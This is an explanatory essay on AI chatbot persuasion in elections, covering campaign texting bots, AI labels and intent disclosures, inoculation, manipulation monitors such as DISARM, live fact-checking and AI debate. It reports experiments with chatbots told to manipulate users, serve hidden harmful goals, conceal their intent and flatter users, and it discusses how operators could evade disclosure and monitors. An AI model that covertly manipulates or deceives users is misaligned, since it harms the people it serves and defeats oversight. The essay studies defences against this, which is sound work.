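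### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can use chatbots to start conversations with voters, and some did so by text in the 2026 midterms. In a survey of campaign professionals by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87% used AI at least several times a week, mostly for research, monitoring the news and drafting. Only 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI," used AI this way, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

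*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a Republican strategist who says that a person almost always writes and sends the first text. The AI takes over if the voter replies. The head of Convos, which sells these systems, says its chatbot answers within 30 seconds and in any language. These chatbots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns can use this information in later messages.

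Most voters who get texts from a campaign's AI chatbot don't reply. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor in the April race used Convos to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 answered, or about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

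Vendors give higher figures. A partner at Vector Political told Javaid that between 5% and 10% of people respond, and that some talk to the chatbot for hours. But he also said his company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Some people may have received several texts, which would explain part of the difference.

Such a chatbot could have changed few votes in Wisconsin. Even if all 10,000 people who replied had a full conversation and one in five switched to Taylor, she would have gained 2,000 votes, or fewer than two for every 1,000 people who received a text. None of the four chatbots in Chen, Kalla and Le's paid experiment in November 2025 persuaded as many as one in five. A gain of 2,000 votes could decide a very close race, but Taylor won easily.

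Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. He argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

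This is good evidence that AI did not dominate the election, but weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a voter's questions as a chatbot can, and polls can be wrong by four points for many other reasons. An effect the size of the one in the Wisconsin example would not show up in polling at all, so the results can't show whether chatbots persuaded the people who talked to them.

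Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, described five covert operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and Tadepalli notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Here too, almost nobody read the arguments, so their persuasiveness was hardly tested.

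### Does reach matter more than skill?

Tadepalli and Simon both see getting people's attention as a bigger obstacle than arguing well. A canvasser has to get someone's attention before saying anything about policy, whereas participants in a paid experiment have already agreed to listen. Tadepalli adds that these participants treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default.

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as having two steps: a person must first receive a message and then accept it. The number of votes an advocate changes is therefore roughly:

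people contacted × share who take part × share of those who change their vote

If a campaign sends 1.1 million texts, 0.9% of recipients reply and one in ten of those who reply change their vote, it gains about 1,000 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would add another 1,000. Raising the reply rate to 5% would add about 4,500 without any improvement in the arguments. Persuading everyone who replies would raise the original gain only tenfold, while a higher reply rate could in principle raise it about a hundredfold.

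By the same reasoning, a less persuasive format can be the better choice if it reaches more people. Simon reports that conversations in the 2025 British experiments were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, depending on the model. A written message that reached twice as many people would therefore have more effect in total, and far more than twice as many people will glance at a text as will reply to one.

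The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of getting one person to listen, divided by the share of listeners who change their minds. In an invented example, if it costs $8 to bring a voter into a conversation and 13% of listeners are persuaded, each persuaded voter costs about $62. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, published in May 2025, uses simulations of real campaign conditions to estimate that persuading a voter by chatbot costs about half to three-quarters as much as by traditional campaigning. It also concludes that traditional methods were much easier to expand at the time. A campaign can buy more advertising whenever it has the money, but a low cost per voter is of little use if few voters will talk to a chatbot. The experiments behind the estimate used Claude 3.5 and 3.7. More persuasive models should lower the cost, though only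 for voters who take part.

One counterargument follows from Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention. Successful politicians are good at getting people to listen, so an AI that became better than they are at persuasion in this sense would presumably learn to do that too. Campaign texting has barely tested this, because a person usually writes the opening message. An AI that wrote thousands of different openings and learned which ones got replies might raise the reply rate considerably.

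But any such gain might not last. The co-founder of a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One Ohio voter described getting up to five political texts a day and being "super, super annoyed." If an opening line wins replies, rival campaigns will copy it until voters learn to ignore it too.

The best reply is that some companies already have an audience. A campaign has to interrupt strangers, but hundreds of millions of people choose to open a chatbot every week. The reach of the company that runs it still depends on what those users want to discuss. The eight-week experiment shows that this is a limit at present, and that steering conversations towards politics irritates people. But the limit comes from users' habits, which can change within a few years. NPR reported in October 2026 that people were asking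 ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms. If that becomes a normal way to prepare for an election, a partisan advocate inside a popular assistant would no longer need to bring up politics itself, and its influence would depend much more on how well it argues.

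## Warnings and disclosure of intent

Before a voter asks a chatbot about the minimum wage, a notice could say that she is talking to an AI. It could also warn that AI systems are sometimes one-sided, or disclose that this one has instructions to persuade her to support an increase. In one experiment, the plain AI notice made no detectable difference, while disclosing the instructions halved the chatbot's effect.

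### Labelling the AI or disclosing its goal

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared these two notices in the last week of July 2026, days before EU law began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Each of the 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for the policy with facts and evidence. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the notices differed.

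The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with an "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the chat. The third group's card also contained an intent disclosure. It said that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including an order not to reveal this goal.

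Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. Every group talked to the advocate, so the differences between groups matter more than the individual figures. The label's estimated effect was close to zero, and the data ruled out an effect much above two points in either direction. The intent disclosure reduced the shift by about 6.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 4.4 to 9.2.

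Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because 98% to 99% of every group, including the control group that saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot when asked. Nearly three in ten people in the control group even reported remembering a label.

AI labels can fail to make a message less persuasive even when readers wouldn't otherwise know who wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested this in 2024 with 1,601 Americans, who read a message written by GPT-4o about a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written it, and 39% thought a person had. Most people who saw a label believed it, yet the views of those told that an AI was the author shifted about as much as everyone else's. Older readers were a partial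 exception, because they responded less favorably to the AI label than to one naming a human expert. Most readers apparently didn't see AI authorship as a reason to discount the argument. A label also doesn't tell them the author's intent or what the message leaves out.

People who saw the intent disclosure reported looking harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. They rated it as more manipulative and about five points colder, though they were not detectably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so their smaller shift in opinion did not come from leaving early. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions after measuring opinions, so the results can't establish that arguing back protected people.

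The card revealed several things at once, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Much of the suspicion may have come from learning that the chatbot had been ordered to hide its goal. If a campaign gave no such order, its card would be milder and might reduce its influence less. But the researchers had told everyone, including the control group, that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Someone who believed a chatbot was a neutral assistant would learn more from an intent disclosure and might react more strongly.

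### A warning about AI in general

A warning can be useful without revealing what a particular chatbot is trying to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short paragraph about language models in general. It explained that the models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

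In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their initial view. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. Averaged over both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%).

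The warning clearly reduced persuasion, but the estimate that it did so by half is rougher than its margin of error suggests. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was only 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people who saw no warning. The two calculations differ partly because they weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 figure is itself very imprecise.

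In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made little difference. The estimated reduction was 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. Perhaps people who know that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can tell which side it is on once it starts arguing.

The warning did not noticeably lower trust in generative AI as a whole. The estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100, and the data were compatible with anything from a 2.4-point drop to a small rise. People seem to have become suspicious of the conversation without losing trust in the technology, at least in the few minutes before they answered.

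Another general warning made little difference in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions. One group read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the last word on contested issues. ChatGPT persuaded this group about as much as the group that read no warning. Telling people that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party cut persuasion by 23%. Adding details about Sam Altman's politics increased the reduction only slightly, to 28%.

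The warning about persuasion may have worked, and the notice about unspecified bias may have failed, because people discount an argument when they have reason to think its errors all favor one side. They could expect this of a chatbot that is meant to persuade them or is biased toward their opponents, while one that merely makes mistakes could err in either direction. But the two studies used different topics and models, and nobody has compared the warning and the notice directly.

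The warnings about party bias also reduced trust more. After reading the strongest warning, people had less general trust in AI chatbots (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). Both effects are small, but the warning was only a single screen of text.

### Shopping and flattery

Disclosing a chatbot's motive does not always help. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so someone choosing blindly would take a promoted book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

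| How participants shopped | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked promoted books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

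The warning and labels removed about six of the 41 percentage points that persuasion had added to the blind-choice rate. That reduction could be due to chance, but the data also fit a reduction of up to about 12 points. Many people failed to identify the promoted books afterwards, even though "Sponsored" had been printed beside them. When the researchers later revealed which books they had promoted, some participants exchanged their book for a dollar. People who had seen the labels did this about as often as those who had not, which suggests that they had not taken the labels in.

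Disclosure worked for policies but not for books, perhaps because a person with an opinion about a policy can keep it, while a shopper has to pick something and may have no better guide than the chatbot. A promoted book could also be just as enjoyable as any other, so shoppers had little to lose by following the advice. If this explanation is right, disclosure may protect voters least on obscure ballot measures, because a voter who has never heard of a proposition is in much the same position as the shopper.

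Flattery poses a different problem because it supports what the user already thinks. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, which had no measurable effect. Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings added that such flattery harms relationships and well-being.

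The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. People may also accept that flattery affects others while doubting that it affects them.

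The stronger warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the effects were similar in size, and the warnings may have modestly reduced the chatbot's influence on that belief as well as changing what people thought of it. The evidence on making amends is clearer, since both estimates were close to zero.

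The finding matters for politics because an AI advocate can flatter supporters as well as argue with opponents. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels also failed to stop models that flatter users from making them overconfident in political discussions. A supporter who is told her views are sound has little reason to look for flaws in them, even after a warning.

### Inoculation

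A warning tells people to expect persuasion but leaves them to find their own counterarguments. Inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, gives them practice by showing them a weakened form of a misleading argument and teaching them why it fails, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) explains that people first have to recognise that someone could attack their view, and then prepare counterarguments in advance. McGuire found that this protects a belief better than giving people more reasons to hold it.

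A lesson on the minimum wage might show a voter a chatbot reply that cites three studies finding no job losses, then reveal the studies the reply left out and have her practise asking for them. She could then ask for omitted studies on any other topic. Orchinik and Rand's warning resembles the first half of such a lesson, since it alerts people to one-sided evidence but gives them no practice in dealing with it.

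Inoculation has a good record against ordinary misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that flags manipulation during a chat, cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people. Inoculation made them better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. But the paper also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got no better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. It is unclear whether these findings apply to a chatbot that mixes manipulation with useful help.

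Most tests involving chatbots have used them as teachers. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some received AI-written material about false rumours, such as claims of mass voting by non-citizens, while a control group received material on other election topics. Everyone then read published articles that repeated the rumours.

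The inoculated voters believed the rumours less, immediately and when the researchers contacted them again after the election. They also became more sceptical of rumours that their own material had not covered. A plain article reduced belief about as well as a conversation with a chatbot. However, only a tenth of participants got the article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. An election office could therefore publish a page of text instead of building a chatbot.

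Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, tested a more active method. Their chatbot, Forty, first took the misleading side on a subject such as binge drinking or dental hygiene, then led the participant to refute it. Participants then read a persuasive five-paragraph essay arguing against the truth. On a 15-point scale, their certainty in the truth fell by an average of 0.5 points if they had first had a session with Forty, compared with 2.2 points if they had no preparation.

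Only 61 people took part, and the result depends on how the data are analyzed. The four methods did not differ significantly in an overall test. When the researchers also accounted for differences between people and topics, Forty's estimated advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

In both studies, the misleading material was a written text, whereas a live advocate can drop an argument that the listener rebuts and move on to another. Each of Forty's lessons covered four misconceptions, and someone prepared for only four would find most of an AI advocate's 37 or so claims new. Linegar and colleagues found wider protection, which gives some hope that practice on a few arguments would help with others. But Komissarov calls inoculation against AI distortion empirically untested, and a partisan advocate that selects true facts may give people no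 false claim to spot.

### How an operator could get around a warning

Even when disclosing intent works, about half the shift remains. A campaign could make up the loss by contacting twice as many people, provided that the disclosure doesn't also discourage them from talking. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants had to complete two exchanges before moving on, while a voter at home could close the chat as soon as she saw the card.

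Disclosure could also make people think less of a campaign. People who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Both ratings shifted by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. A campaign that expects this reaction has a good reason not to disclose its instructions voluntarily.

An operator who wants to keep its goal secret can leave the card out or print a misleading one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. In the book experiment, however, instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced its success by about 20 percentage points, far more than the "Sponsored" labels did. Covert argument also had little effect in the eight-week basic income trial. Velez and colleagues conclude from that trial that an AI company would have to persuade people overtly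 to have much influence, and that regulators could control overt persuasion more easily and customers would be more likely to resent it.

If so, intent disclosure would apply where persuasion is strongest. The main gap is a hidden slant in a conversation already about the subject, such as when a user asks how to vote, because no card would warn her. This kind of slant was more persuasive in the same team's social media test.

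General warnings have an advantage because they don't depend on the operator's honesty, since a school, a newspaper or an election authority could issue one. But participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments read the warning just before the conversation. Someone who hears it in a civics lesson may not think of it months later when she asks a chatbot about a ballot measure.

A permanent banner about political persuasion would solve the timing problem, but users might stop noticing it because few chatbot conversations touch on politics. Nobody has yet measured how quickly such a warning loses its effect, since the main experiments each tested it in a single conversation.

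### Sound arguments lose force too

Suppose chatbots discuss ten issues with a voter and move her 12 points on each, towards the view with better evidence on six and away from it on four. She ends up a net 24 points closer to the evidence. A warning that halved every shift would leave her only 12 points closer. If the chatbots had moved her towards the view with better evidence on only four issues, she would have ended up 24 points further from the evidence, and the warning would have reduced that to 12.

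A warning is more valuable if it weakens bad arguments more than good ones, and the experiments on political persuasion don't show whether any warning does this. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. They also note that both sides had reasonable arguments on the issues they tested, so the results may not apply to factual beliefs. A direct test would give people the same warning before they talked to either an honest advocate or a misleading one.

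The closest evidence is discouraging. The party-bias warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested weakened truthful arguments for what most economists believe. The warnings contained only true information, but they gave each party different facts. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. This selection made the same chatbot look like an opponent to both parties.

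Politicians can also warn people about biased AI, without a researcher's concern for accuracy. Trump has often called AI "woke", and in 2025 he issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Musk has made similar complaints about the data companies use to train models. Some models do lean left, so the complaint can be fair. But a party that persuades its supporters to distrust a chatbot also protects its own false claims from correction.

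## AI tools that check or oppose the advocate

A warning leaves the user to check the advocate's claims herself. She can't keep up with an advocate that makes dozens of claims in one conversation, but a second AI system could. It might watch for manipulative tactics, look up each claim, or argue the other side. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to a human pace, it lost its lead over coached debaters, so an equally fast helper might remove much of an advocate's advantage. However, the user still has to read what the helper writes.

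### Monitors that flag manipulation during a chat

*AI Watchdog* describes a monitor that appears as an animated dog beside the chat window. After each exchange, the software sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate model, which checks for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favouring one brand. If it finds one, the dog barks and the software displays a short prompt with the name of the suspected tactic and a request to think again. The software doesn't change the reply or recommend a choice.

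The researchers tested the monitor on 150 Americans, 30 in each of five groups. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to manipulate them at ten set points. Participants without a monitor followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those who saw a dismissible prompt. One recommendation was for a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without a monitor chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible prompt.

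Making people type an answer to each prompt worked less well (63.0%), as did briefing them on the tactics beforehand (about 60%). Neither result differed significantly from the result with no monitor. The researchers suggest that typing an answer may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message.

Participants could also click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative. Across the experiment, 80% flagged none of the ten. Those with the dismissable prompt flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, and those without a monitor flagged 3.7%. The dog changed people's choices but did not make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, though with groups of 30, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Spotting a tactic did not reliably protect people. They were most likely to flag the chatbot when it claimed human memories or feelings, but they still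 followed 73% of the recommendations that came with such claims.

About a third of the dog's alerts came when the script called for no manipulation. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't show whether false alarms also led people to reject good advice.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed monitor. Their 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects, and the chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of them, the chat window included DISARM, which works as follows:

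1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice says that it could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in that reply (emotional, cognitive or social).
2. A small tag marks every reply that uses a manipulative tactic.
3. If the user clicks on a tagged reply, the software highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may affect her, and states the hidden goal it may serve.
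4. A summary shows how often the chatbot has used each kind of pressure so far.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the hidden goal without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. Participants who had DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). Even so, about 40% of their messages contained no pushback, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

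However, the chatbot planned its tactics before writing each reply, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. A monitor in ordinary use would have to detect the tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to do this, its answers matched those of two human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The 12-point reduction therefore shows what a monitor with almost perfect information could achieve. Some of the reduction may also come from revealing the chatbot's goal, since disclosing intent alone halved an advocate's effect in another experiment.

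Neither monitor was tested on politics, and a monitor might find little to flag in a partisan advocate's arguments. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4 and several smaller models could find 23 persuasion techniques in synthetic text. The models easily found appeals to fear and authority, but they often scored below 0.2 out of 1 at finding red herrings, which distract from the point. Current models would probably do better, but an advocate that calmly lists true facts on one side may not use any of these techniques.

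### Checking claims as they arrive

A live fact-checker would identify the claims in a reply, search the web for evidence on each, rate them, and mark the doubtful ones before the user reads on. Much of the technology already exists. In the British experiments of 2025, software rated claims this way, but only after the conversations ended.

Even a fairly accurate checker would raise many false alarms. Suppose six of an advocate's 37 claims are false, and the checker correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. On average, it would catch 5.4 of the false claims and wrongly mark 3.1 of the 31 true ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be mistaken. *AI Watchdog* cites a controlled experiment in which live monitoring helped people tell true claims from false ones without measurably adding to their mental effort, but a faulty monitor steered them away from accurate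 information.

Correcting false claims can have a large effect, as Costello and colleagues showed when they rebutted an AI's case for conspiracy theories point by point. But the user would probably have to keep the checker running. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it.

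A fact-checker that caught every false statement would still find no errors in a case built on accurate but selective evidence. To correct the selection, a tool has to supply the facts that the advocate left out.

### Why rivals might reveal what one side hides

A second AI could act as an opposing advocate. It would read each reply from the first advocate, work out which side it favours, search for the best evidence for the other side, and show the user a short answer beside the original. The user could then question either AI.

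Economists have studied when this kind of rivalry works. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who is the only investigator gets 60 of 100 defendants convicted, 30 of them innocent. If a defence lawyer can also order tests, and must also by law report the results, she orders one that separates the guilty from the innocent among the 60, and the judge convicts only 30. The prosecutor cannot take that information back. But he can guarantee 30 convictions by ordering a test that shows exactly who is guilty, so neither side can make the other do worse than it would if the judge knew the full truth.

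Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that when persuaders want exactly opposite things, the listener typically learns the whole truth. But they show that competition can reduce what she learns if each persuader has only a very limited choice of tests. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, likewise found that rivalry does not always bring out more information. The condition under which rivals always reveal at least as much as they would by colluding is, roughly, that each can add alone whatever the others have left out. Two AI advocates with the same access to research come close to meeting this condition, but an opponent that can't open the study behind a claim does not meet it.

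The theory also assumes that the listener can take in everything without spending time or effort, which matters in the earlier minimum wage example. Suppose there are 30 equally strong facts, 18 for the rise and 12 against it. If the two advocates present all of them, the net advantage of six facts is enough to make the voter 92% confident that the rise helps workers.

Now suppose she has time for only six facts from each advocate. Each could almost certainly find six that helped their case whichever side was right, so she should stay at 50%. The opponent keeps a one-sided case from misleading her, but she still doesn't know which side the evidence favours. She would learn more if the advocates also had to say how many facts they had found on each side and could challenge each other's counts.

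### One AI advocate or two

Researchers first tested opposing AI advocates to learn whether people could supervise more knowledgeable AI systems by listening to two of them debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The advocates, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, had the story's text and could quote from it, and software showed the judges which quotations were genuine.

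Human judges were right 60% of the time with no advocate, 78% after hearing one that argued for a randomly chosen answer, and 88% after hearing two. The total word limit was the same for one advocate or two, so the second did not help simply by adding text. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive, this time with language models as judges. Making a lone advocate more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, but making two opposing advocates more persuasive raised it, because the one defending the right answer gained more. This is the most encouraging result for the hope that rivalry could contain a very persuasive AI, but it depends on the verified quotations. Without them, the researchers point out, the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

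In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a more political subject. They recruited 68 Americans and others online to judge whether claims about subjects such as masks were true. Half the participants held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those views. In some sessions, one GPT-4o advocate argued that a claim was true or false, with an even chance of being right. In others, two advocates argued against each other. In both, the advocates had reference sources and participants could ask questions.

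Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advocates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The advantage of having two advocates was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The average for a single advocate combines two very different situations, which can be separated using the paper's detailed results:

| What participants heard | Final judgments that were correct |
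|---|---|
| One advocate, arguing for the correct answer | 84% |
| One advocate, arguing for the wrong answer | 37% |
| Two advocates, one on each side | 70% |

Adding an opponent therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points when the first advocate was right and raised it by 33 when the first advocate was wrong. On these figures, an opponent improves accuracy overall if the first advocate is right less than about 70% of the time. An opponent makes sense against an advocate that would argue its side regardless of the facts, but could do harm if it automatically contradicted a reliable assistant.

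*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one advocate left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

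Carro and colleagues' results give a busy user little reason to rely on a third model to read the debate and report who won. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### How an opposing advocate could fail

In these experiments, both advocates were copies of one model, so neither was more skilled, but a voter's free assistant might face a campaign's best system. Khan and colleagues found that when people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the advocate for the right answer had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotations. Earlier work had also found that judges could favour whoever spoke second, so Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time.

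If the same model argues both sides and its training data leave out an important study, neither advocate will mention it. If post-training has made the model better at arguing for one side, that side keeps its advantage. Using models from different companies should help, though their training data may have similar gaps. Some indirect evidence comes from experiments in which Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from three companies and gave them different personas, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%.

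Some flawed arguments, which researchers call obfuscated arguments, also take a lot of work to expose. Suppose a case against the minimum wage rests on a statistical analysis with 50 steps, and each step looks 98% likely to be sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An opponent could be right that the analysis probably contains an error but be unable to say where. The user would then see a detailed argument met with only a vague objection.

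The opposing AI can be effective without hiding its purpose. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce the effect of its arguments against their conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by about nine points. Disclosing intent did make the policy advocate that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested less persuasive, but their notice also disclosed that the AI had been told to keep its goal secret.

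Getting people to use such a tool may be harder. An early version of DISARM had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic, but testers found it overwhelming and rarely used it. Even after the final version warned participants about manipulation, only 5.5% of their messages asked for another perspective, and 1.1% asked for sources or proof. If 5% of voters installed a monitor that removed 78% of an advocate's effect, the total effect on the electorate would fall by only about 4%, and probably by less, because the people who installed it would tend to be suspicious already.

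A browser or phone could switch the tool on by default, but the company behind it would then have considerable influence over political conversations. *AI Watchdog* warns that a monitor commenting on another system's replies is a second layer of persuasion, and calls for independent auditors to check it. The paper also argues that the monitor should run on the user's own device, because it has to read every message and 82% of people in one survey considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. That would protect privacy, but a model small enough to run on a laptop will usually be weaker than the one it is checking.

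### Political questions have no answer key

Khan, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues could all count correct answers, but nobody can do this for a question such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Part of that disagreement is factual, such as how many jobs a rise would cost, and an AI opponent could help with that part. The rest is about how to weigh a worker's pay against a café owner's livelihood. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the side arguing for the correct answer had an advantage, but on a question of values, two equally skilled advocates might cancel each other out.

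Researchers could instead test whether people who had heard both sides were better informed. They could ask a voter to state the strongest argument against her own view, or to name a fact that the first advocate had left out. They could also check whether her opinion changed when she later read more evidence.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as the other side. Claims about COVID-19 were either true or false, but a minimum wage can be set at many levels, vary by region, or be replaced by a tax credit for low-paid workers. If the first advocate argues for a large national increase and the opponent argues for none, the voter may never hear the case for anything in between.

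## Rules for developers and limits in law

An opposing advocate answers a one-sided case after a model has made it. Developers can act earlier by training a model to stay balanced unless someone asks it to take a side. Governments can set limits for both developers and campaigns.

### What Claude and ChatGPT may argue

Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from its model in a document called Claude's constitution. On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals who deal with the public do. But Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, so a user should be able to get an essay for or against raising the minimum wage. Anthropic does not count such an essay as a lie, because Claude and the user both know that Claude isn't giving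 its own view.

Anthropic gives scale as one reason for this restraint, since Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. A newspaper columnist who gets the minimum wage wrong misleads her own readers and will be contradicted by other columnists, whereas a popular model could repeat the mistake in millions of private conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for publishing rules, which is that a few people should not control AI. Outsiders can criticise published rules, but the company still writes them.

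OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

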